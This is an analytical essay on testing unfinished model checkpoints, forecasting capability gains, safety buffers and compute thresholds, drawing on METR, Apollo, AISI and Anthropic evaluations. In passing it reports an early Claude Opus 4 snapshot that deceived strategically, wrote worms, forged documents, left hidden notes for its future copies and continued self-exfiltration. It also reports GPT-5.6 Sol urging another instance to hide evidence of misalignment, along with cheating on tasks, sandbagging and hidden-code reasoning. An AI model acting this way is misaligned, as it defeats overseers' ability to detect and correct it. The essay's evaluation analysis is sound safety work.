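| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint, and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
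| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a draft report |

The warning about the bug came eight days into the work and two days before the draft. METR does not say what the bug was, or whether it affected the weights or only the software that ran them. It seems more likely that the bug affected only the software, since METR mentions no replacement checkpoint.

METR collected nearly all its published results, including the time horizon, after the warning. It had two days to do this before sending its draft, and perhaps a few more before publication. This was presumably possible because it already had the tasks and scaffold ready from the early checkpoint.

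Three pieces of evidence still came partly or wholly from the early checkpoint, and some apply to the final checkpoint better than others. METR identified the seven faulty tasks by reviewing the early checkpoint's failed runs. That finding applies well to the final checkpoint because the faults are in the tasks themselves, but the review could have missed faults in tasks that only the final checkpoint failed.

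The search for signs of sandbagging applies less well to the released model. METR examined reasoning from 31 runs on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, and 11 of those runs came from the early checkpoint. A few days of training are unlikely to turn an honest model into one that hides its abilities, but the sample was already small, and excluding those 11 runs removes about a third of the evidence from research tasks.

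The contribution of the early runs is clearest in the two long programming projects, where only two of the five failed attempts at each used the final checkpoint. Five failures in five independent attempts rule out a true success rate above 45% with 95% confidence, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Two failures in two attempts rule out only rates above 78%. METR's comparison with GPT-5, which had also failed five times, therefore depends on treating the two checkpoints as one model.

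The dates also affect how far readers can rely on OpenAI's assurances. METR had asked for them the day after receiving the first checkpoint. OpenAI's most important answers arrived one day before METR learned which checkpoint was final, and two days before the warning about the bug. OpenAI may have reviewed its answers afterwards, but METR does not say so. An assurance about a model still in training needs a date and a named checkpoint, or it may describe weights the developer has already replaced.

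### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has tested unfinished models since its earliest evaluations. In early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at both. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the released GPT-4 had a longer context and solved problems better, which were improvements relevant to the earlier versions' weaknesses. In 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and in March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Findings of limited ability from such tests need a safety margin, because further training may have made the released model more capable.

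OpenAI provided better access for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final checkpoint, a version with its raw reasoning visible, and a "railfree" version. METR does not explain the term, but it presumably means a model without the usual guardrails. Comparing the railfree version with the final checkpoint can show whether a low score reflects weak ability or a refusal to help. This access removed one source of doubt, but the time-horizon result was still unreliable, mainly because of cheating.

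The result in METR's June report soon applied to only one of two models with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July. On 6 August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the previous one. OpenAI called these the July and August versions, and METR had not tested the August version that ChatGPT users received.

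Published comparison scores can shift for the same reason. In an earlier card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. Even so, an evaluator fitting a trend should use the score for the specific version being studied.

### Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

The tested checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 differed especially widely from the released model. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for deception and sabotage in an early snapshot. Apollo found that it used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. When the snapshot schemed, it sometimes tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model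 could not cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a particular use. Most of Apollo's tests had a system prompt telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and changed its alignment training in several ways.

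The released model behaved differently from early snapshots on Anthropic's own tests. In one test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic also greatly reduced a weakness to prompts that supply the first words of a harmful answer as if the model had written them, although the final model remained slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors.

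Some faults survived into the released model because Anthropic addressed them too late. For example, if an early snapshot believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the released model still largely showed the behaviour. So an evaluator cannot assume that a developer has removed a fault just because it knew about it before release.

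Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its automated audits, Anthropic believed the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but called it strange not to bring Apollo back after such a severe warning. That criticism seems fair. Anthropic (2025) notes in its pilot report on sabotage risk that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic could not easily have run them itself.

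METR later examined part of this history while reviewing the pilot report. It had permission to discuss the early checkpoint with Apollo. It also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots, what Anthropic had done about it and whether that had worked. Anthropic supplied evidence, which METR did not publish. The review gave outsiders a view of the fixes, but it relied on Anthropic's evidence rather than a new test.

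Apollo's results do not show how often the released Opus 4 schemes, because Anthropic changed the behaviour that produced them. They are better evidence of what Opus 4 can do, because safety training mostly teaches a model not to use a skill. If an early snapshot could write a crude worm, the released model probably still can if somebody gets past its training. The snapshot's most obvious fault may also have hidden others. When a model follows almost any instruction to deceive, an evaluator has trouble telling whether it would ever deceive without one.

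Early tests can also make later ones less informative if the developer trains on what they reveal. Findings from Anthropic's alignment tests influenced how much harmlessness training Opus 4 received and how much that training emphasised system prompts. As an experiment, Anthropic made a few dozen reinforcement learning prompts with the same tool it used for its automated audits. It reports no appreciable change in behaviour, even on the narrow topics the prompts covered, and the audit tool writes new scenarios each time. With more prompts or a fixed test, a good final score might only have reflected training for the test.

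### A quick check on the final Opus 4.6

AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. AISI found no attempts to sabotage safety research, and the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for both its main test snapshot and the final model. Anthropic had no equivalent confirmation from Apollo for Opus 4.

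Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the outputs often included remarks that the model was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

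Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that three days allow for little more than limited automated tests. That may understate AISI's work, but the Apollo case supports the point. Evaluators need enough time to test a second checkpoint for it to be useful.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

Testing a series of checkpoints shows whether each ability was rising, flat or falling during training, which a single checkpoint cannot show. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each major model. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, it tested checkpoints with ordinary safety training, "helpful-only" checkpoints without it, and the final release candidate. Some Opus 4.6 checkpoints did best on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so the model was not uniformly better at the end of training.

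Anthropic therefore collected scores from all the snapshots when it assessed dangerous capabilities, and for Opus 4.6 many of the published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. This is sensible caution, since a skill that appeared in one snapshot may be recoverable from the released model. But it makes the scores harder to compare with other companies' scores. If four snapshots are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation too high. An evaluator should not plot such a score on a capability trend beside scores from models with only one snapshot tested.

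A series of snapshots can also reveal an ability that disappears. If a model learned to sandbag partway through training, its scores on some dangerous tasks might fall while it otherwise improved. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks with at least five trials on two or more snapshots. Using 30 resampled trials, it flagged a task if the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of any later snapshot's. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a flag requires the earlier average to be about one standard deviation higher.

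Eight tasks met this condition.

| Flagged tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| 2 on AI research | Scores were close to the maximum and prone to cheating; even the worst snapshot did well |
| 3 on weapons of mass destruction | Later snapshots refused more often, while the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly |
| 1 on cybersecurity | A quirk in short contexts, with no effect in a longer one |
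| 2 on weapons of mass destruction | No clear cause; a brief investigation suggested harmless variation |

The three cases of refusal show why safety-trained and helpful-only versions belong in the same series. Without the helpful-only snapshot, Anthropic would have found it harder to tell a refusal from a lost or hidden ability. The two unexplained cases involve the kind of task on which hidden ability would be most dangerous, though they are not alarming on their own.

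In a separate check, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Researchers read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging could escape both checks if the model never mentioned it.

The check for falling scores would also miss a model that had underperformed since the first snapshot, because its scores would never drop, and one that concealed only its latest gains, because its scores would stay flat. To notice this, an evaluator needs some idea of how much the score should have risen, which can come from training compute or from related skills. Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous abilities with harmless ones that draw on the same knowledge, and was suspicious because Opus 4.6 improved more on harmless biology tests than on dangerous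 ones.

A checkpoint's position in the training run helps to show whether its results apply to the final model. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 hid information in its written reasoning, for example by using bullet points or numbers as a code. It retrained the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, with the reasoning either as an earlier checkpoint wrote it or in paraphrase, which should have destroyed any code. The two versions did about equally well on a mathematics contest. The test was too expensive to repeat on the final model, but Anthropic argued that a code would develop gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning had taken place before the tested checkpoint.

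That is a reasonable argument, and readers can judge it only because Anthropic said roughly where in training the checkpoint came from. The same system card reports that, because of a technical error, the model's private reasoning affected rewards in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly in the later parts of training. So few episodes probably made no difference, but a test on a checkpoint from partway through training could miss some of the effect of a larger error of this kind.

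For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again based its decision on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. The system card states that, unless otherwise noted, all results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. That statement does not specify how much training separated the snapshots.

### What a checkpoint record should contain

An evaluator needs a short record for every checkpoint it tests:

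- An identifier that no other version shares. A product name is not enough, as the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol show.
- The checkpoint's position in the run, preferably as the share of planned pretraining and reinforcement learning compute already spent.
- The training that followed, stage by stage, with its purpose and rough compute.
- Whether the deployed model has the same weights, and any differences in safeguards, context length, tools or default reasoning effort.
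- Known bugs, with the dates on which they may have affected results.

METR eventually knew which Codex-Max checkpoint was final and had a warning about the bug, but it did not state in its public report what training OpenAI did between 4 and 7 November. In the assurance checklist it sent Anthropic in 2025, METR's only question about earlier checkpoints was whether the model was seen to sandbag or otherwise mislead evaluators at any point in training. METR did not ask which checkpoint it had tested. This mattered less in that review because the models were already public, but the question would be important before a release.

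The identifier could include a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does. Publishing it with the system card would commit the developer to a claim about which weights it released. The fingerprint alone would not prove that the evaluator had tested the same weights, since someone who only sends text to the company's servers can't inspect the weights file, though a security auditor inside the company could.

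An outside evaluator can make a weaker check by repeating some tests after release, much as AISI did. Fifty interactions with each version would usually be enough to detect a large change, such as refusals rising from 26% to 60%. Changes in rare behaviour take many more interactions to detect. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, and reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1,000 interactions with each version.

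The law requires only parts of such a record. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as regimes that apply to its models. The California law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The EU Code calls for developers to describe the versions they release, including differences in risk and safeguards. Neither appears to require a developer to identify the checkpoint that outsiders tested or disclose how much training followed.

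## Predicting further gains before a model is finished

Testing a model on the day of its release is too late to catch some dangers. By then, staff may have used it inside the company for weeks, and an intruder could have copied its weights. The two dangers METR considered for GPT-5 were AI that greatly speeds up research and AI that evades shutdown. Both could appear before the public gets access, so METR focused its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mostly on what OpenAI might build next. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI shared incidents it had found by monitoring internal use, including some in which the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

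A forecast gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, improve security or change its plans. To make one, an evaluator needs a score from an unfinished model and the schedule for the rest of its training.

### From a checkpoint's score to a forecast

Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint with a time horizon of 4 hours, and the developer supplies this schedule (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Planned (10^24 FLOP) | Spent | Remaining |
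|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each remaining stage of training needs its own forecast, because compute has different effects in different stages. The developer has spent 87% of the planned compute. If every operation counted equally, the remaining training would scale up compute by a factor of about 1.15, and the horizon would rise to 4.4 hours by the rough formula above. But reinforcement learning is only half complete, and it has recently added far more capability per operation than pretraining. Safety fine-tuning will add little to the total compute but could change how often the model refuses.

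A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining performs worse than a finished model that used the same amount of compute. This is because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and loss falls noticeably as they do so. An evaluator who plots the checkpoint among finished models will therefore underestimate how well the model will perform once training ends. Developers can avoid this by putting a copy of the checkpoint through a short version of the final phase before testing it.

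### Predicting loss and then task scores

For pretraining, developers forecast the loss first and then work out what that loss means for a task. The loss forecast uses the same curve as the compute multiplier:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−α)

The developer fits it to small models that it has trained to completion, then puts in the compute planned for the large run. A second curve converts loss to a task score:

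score = M / (1 + e^(k(L − Lm)))

Here M is the highest score any model could reach, Lm is the loss at which a model gets half of M, and k sets how quickly the score rises as loss falls.

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023. Shortly after the run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For this it skipped the conversion from loss and fitted a curve directly:

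−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are new constants here. This forecast also did well, with more qualifications. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It plotted one group and reported that the forecasts for the other five did almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

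On another task, hindsight neglect, GPT-4 broke the trend. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at it, so a forecast from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

Small models often score so low that their results fit very different curves. In this invented example, loss follows the formula exactly, and two conversion curves differ mainly in their ceiling M:

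| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.10 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 1.98 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 10^23 | 1.88 | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 1.74 | 77% | 45% |

No realistic test on the three small runs could tell the two curves apart, yet their forecasts for the large model differ by 32 points. The ceiling might be 50% because half the tasks are faulty or need a skill that text alone does not teach. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show which curve is right.

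Some skills also seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these skills emergent abilities. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Steady improvement on single steps can look like a sudden jump when the metric counts only finished tasks. For example, if a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right half the time completes 0.1% of tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 95% it completes 60%.

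This suggests forecasting the smoother measure and converting it to a task completion rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast is 95% per step and the true figure is 90%, the model completes 35% of ten-step tasks instead of 60%. The jump can be harmful even if the underlying measure is smooth. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks cares whether the whole attack works, and that can change quickly.

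OpenAI's method for predicting HumanEval performance works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Many dangerous tasks fail this condition because small models never complete them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem by fine-tuning small models on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used the shift to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, and in some cases could tell whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have it. OpenAI's extrapolation of loss covered a far larger increase in compute, ten-thousandfold, but at recent growth rates even a fourfold increase in raw compute takes about a year, and that much warning would be useful.

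In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results and found that task scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

A forecast based on models' release dates failed badly in 2026. The Think Fast project measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Based on data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes later in 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above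 the forecast for 2028. Unlike the forecasters, OpenAI knew how it was training Astra, so it was in a much better position to see a jump coming.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Loss on ordinary text says little about what reinforcement learning will add, so that stage needs a different curve. The most thorough public attempt to find one is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and set aside 1,000 similar problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

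R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula applies to a fixed starting model and a fixed set of training problems.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of each run and then let the run continue:

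| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Predicted up to | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2× |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8× |
| Repeat runs and variations on the method | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2× |

In each case the later results stayed close to the predicted curve. Three repeats of the same run gave an error margin of about ±0.02 on the ceiling A, which was 0.61 for the recommended method. The fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress was too irregular to be useful.

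The ceiling, A, depends on the method, and small technical details can move it. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some settings looked worse at first but ended up ahead. For example, letting the model write 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. An evaluator therefore can't apply one developer's curve to another developer's method, or a previous model's curve to the next model if the method has changed.

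These extrapolations are also short compared with the increases in compute that companies make. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. For increases that large, the choice of formula becomes critical. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. According to the paper, the S-curve's plateau usually appears only late in training, after most runs have stopped. Both formulas fitted the observed data almost perfectly. Predictions for maths were highly reliable up to twice the compute, while those for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier.

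To see how much this matters for the schedule above, suppose the model's score on practice tasks follows an S-curve with R0 = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and Cmid = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Reinforcement learning compute (10^24 FLOP) | S-curve | Fixed gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 (the tested checkpoint) | 47% | 47% |
| 8 (end of the planned run) | 52% | 53% |
| 40 (a later model) | 58% | 69% |

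The two laws' forecasts differ by about one point for the rest of this run, so either is fairly safe to use. After a tenfold increase like the one from o1 to o3, they differ by 11 points. A forecast for the next generation therefore depends on which law the evaluator assumes, and the early data aren't enough to choose between them.

An accurate forecast of scores on practice problems may also be a poor guide to danger. With small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on held-out practice problems kept rising. They left tasks with many rounds of action, such as operating a computer, to future work, and evaluators worry most about those tasks. Anthropic told METR whether Opus 4's final SWE-bench score matched early extrapolations, but that comparison concerned a skill close to the training tasks.

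Large increases in reinforcement learning have also disappointed forecasters. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes an earlier expectation that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning might produce time horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Companies did scale it up greatly, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. A forecaster who knows that a developer plans ten times as much reinforcement learning still needs some evidence of where the gains begin to slow.

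### METR's six-month projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had no public loss curves or training schedule to work from when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Instead, it extrapolated the time horizon by date and tried to find a level that OpenAI's models would almost certainly stay below for six months.

METR began with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, with repeats, and redoing the calculation each time. It drew groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then individual runs. Each sample gave one estimate of Codex-Max's horizon, measured at 2 hours 42 minutes, and one of how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing.

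METR then moved the starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use before the release. If horizons double every four months, this shift raises every later value by about 40%. METR extended each sample forwards and took the 97.5th percentile for each future date, which only one sample in forty exceeds. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

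About 220 days separate the shifted starting date from the end of April. To grow from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in that time, the horizon would have to double about every three months. If Codex-Max's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling every six months would be enough. The projection therefore allows for either unusually fast growth or a serious underestimate of the starting point, but not both at their extremes.

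METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, so it rounded up generously and used 20 hours as its ceiling. It had chosen the 60 days before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident, and METR judged the ceiling justified. Outsiders can't tell whether the information was about the delay before release, planned compute or something else.

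Finally, METR considered whether a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, and thought it would not. The model would still fail at least half the time on projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would also often fail at day-long tasks. Speeding up research tenfold would require automating engineering almost completely, because in some areas reviewing and correcting the AI's code already takes a person more than a tenth of the time that writing it would.

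METR also argued that models do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, which makes the horizon a cautious measure. Later data support this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal figures published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. But the gap had roughly tripled since June 2026, so an evaluator can't convert benchmark results to real work by dividing by a fixed number.

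### How the projection held up

METR changed its measuring instrument during the forecast period. In January 2026 it enlarged its task suite, and METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes instead of 138, a rise of 55%. The horizon of o3 rose by 29%. If Codex-Max shifted as much as GPT-5, the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes becomes almost 21 hours on the new suite, and the 20-hour ceiling becomes 31 hours. (This conversion is rough, and METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.)

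GPT-5.6 Sol is a demanding test of the projected limit because METR measured it in June, two months after the projected date. Its standard horizon was 11.3 hours, below the original projection and well below the converted one. If a June model was below the limit, OpenAI's April models probably were too. But the 11.3-hour figure counts cheating attempts as failures, and discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, far above the limit.

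Growth over the whole year gives another rough check. Faisal reports that METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Codex-Max's horizon, converted to the January suite, was 4.2 hours. Growing from there to 40 hours in a year takes 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. On that path, OpenAI's released models would have reached about 11 hours at the end of April 2026, and models 60 days ahead of release about 16 hours, both below 21 hours. METR changed its tasks again for the November update, and most of the human times behind it are estimates, so this agreement may be partly luck.

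The upper bound probably held, but by less than its percentile suggests. The bootstrap measured uncertainty about tasks and runs, but not about which period best represents the current trend. In January, METR published doubling times for models since 2024 of 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. Applying the 89-day rate and the 60-day shift to the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes gives 15 hours by the end of April. An ordinary choice of trend therefore produces a central forecast above METR's 97.5th percentile, though still below the 20-hour ceiling. METR had acknowledged in its report that it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future and had been making such projections for only eight months.

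Errors in the human task times would mostly cancel out in this kind of forecast if they shifted the starting point and the later measurement similarly. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Such an error would still matter when comparing a projection with a fixed danger level. A bias that grows with task length could also distort the growth rate, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

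Another forecast from the same period was clearly too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, she already thought this was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra was at about 40 hours with a month left in the year. Cotra was predicting the most likely result, while METR was looking for a level that models would not reach, which is the kind of number needed to rule out danger.

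Such ceilings can also be checked only if the test still works at that level. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If an OpenAI model had passed 20 hours that spring, METR could have seen that it was very capable, but could not have said with confidence that it had exceeded the forecast.

### Setting a safety buffer

A forecast can also determine how early a developer should react. A safety buffer is the gap between the level of capability that would be dangerous and a lower warning level that triggers safeguards or a pause. The developer sets the warning level low enough that the training between two tests can't carry a model from just below it to past the dangerous level:

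warning level = dangerous level / (largest gain between tests × measurement error)

Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and tests its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute. Training continues while evaluators run the tests and managers decide what to do, which adds another factor of 1.5. The model could therefore gain a sixfold scale-up before anyone acts on a result. By the rough formula, that lengthens the horizon by

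2^(ln 6) ≈ 3.5

Without measurement error, the warning level would be 40 / 3.5, or about 11.5 hours. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of two, the developer has to halve the warning level to about 6 hours. The formula is also uncertain. At the fast end of the range given earlier, where each 2.2-fold increase in effective compute doubles the horizon, the warning level falls to about 4 hours.

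A buffer this wide makes the developer act on models that are probably far from dangerous. Testing more often narrows it. If the developer tested after each 1.5-fold increase and paused training until the results were in, the warning level could rise to about 15 hours, even with the same measurement error. Better measurement would help more than either change, because the factor of two for measurement error applies however often the developer tests.

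The calculation assumes that the developer knows the largest possible gain, which is doubtful when it introduces a new kind of training. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 corresponded to an effective scale-up of about 80 times, achieved with much less raw compute. By the rough formula, that would lengthen a horizon about 21 times. With the same allowance for measurement error, the warning level would have to be about one hour to leave room for such a gain, and many harmless models have passed that level. It makes more sense to schedule extra tests early in any new stage, so that the developer can see how steeply scores are rising and recalculate. Evaluators need the training schedule in advance to do this.

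### Forecasts tied to time and compute

METR preferred forecasts defined by inputs, such as calendar time and compute, partly because the definition it had used for GPT-5 was circular. It also hoped to set up ways to catch breaks in the trend early. Its Codex-Max projection excluded "particularly large compute scaleups", but METR gave no number for how large a scaleup that meant.

The rough formula can supply a compute limit for such a forecast. Going from a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about an 18-fold increase in effective compute. If each doubling takes only 2.2 times as much compute, a tenfold increase is enough. At the average growth of 24-fold a year, effective compute would grow only fivefold in six months, which would bring the horizon to about 8 hours. METR could have written that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours until May 2026,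 as long as effective compute grew less than tenfold from Codex-Max. OpenAI would know before starting a larger run that the forecast no longer applied. If a model passed 20 hours on less compute, the forecast would have been wrong, and evaluators would learn that they had underestimated how much the horizon grows with compute.

Inputs also matter if growth in compute slows. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions a paper on this question that a METR staff member co-wrote, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In it, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker observe that training compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that better algorithms also come from spending on compute, because researchers need chips for experiments, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under OpenAI's own projections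 of its future compute, their model predicts that an 80% horizon of one month will arrive seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

A slowdown in compute growth would make little difference to a forecast of a few months. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Starting from Codex-Max, the horizon after six months would be 3.6 hours instead of 4.9, a difference METR's test could hardly detect. After three years, it would be 16 hours instead of 95.

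The model's weak point is its assumption that algorithms depend on compute in this fixed way, and recent evidence is against it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year without compute growing any faster than before. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, which took little extra compute to expand while it made up a small share of training, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 as that share becomes large. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown so far. METR also found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute, which is even harder to reconcile with a proportional rule. If AI now produces many of the better methods, as METR believes, slower growth in compute would delay dangerous capabilities by less than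 the model predicts.

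## Compute thresholds and the figures needed to apply them

Compute thresholds can be relative or absolute. Relative thresholds apply when compute has grown by a set factor since the last model the developer tested. Absolute thresholds apply when a model's total training compute passes a fixed number of operations. AI companies wrote relative thresholds into their safety policies in 2023 and 2024, and governments have written absolute ones into law.

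To apply a fourfold threshold for effective compute, a developer needs the raw compute of both models, the compute multiplier between them, and a record of which model it last tested in full. To apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it needs only one model's total compute, but that total must include every stage the rule covers, even the training of a base model two years earlier. Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data matters little when comparing two similar models, but it can make a model that is over a fixed threshold appear to be under it.

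### The companies' effective-compute triggers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

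The factors can be converted into time and capability using the earlier average of 24-fold annual growth in effective compute and the rough formula for time horizons.

| Trigger | Time to reach it at average growth | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.6 months | 1.6× |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023) | 5.2 months | 2.6× |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 6.8 months | 3.5× |

At that pace, the three-month limit would usually have applied before the fourfold or sixfold trigger did. The compute triggers mattered mainly when scale jumped suddenly, such as in a run ten times larger than the last.

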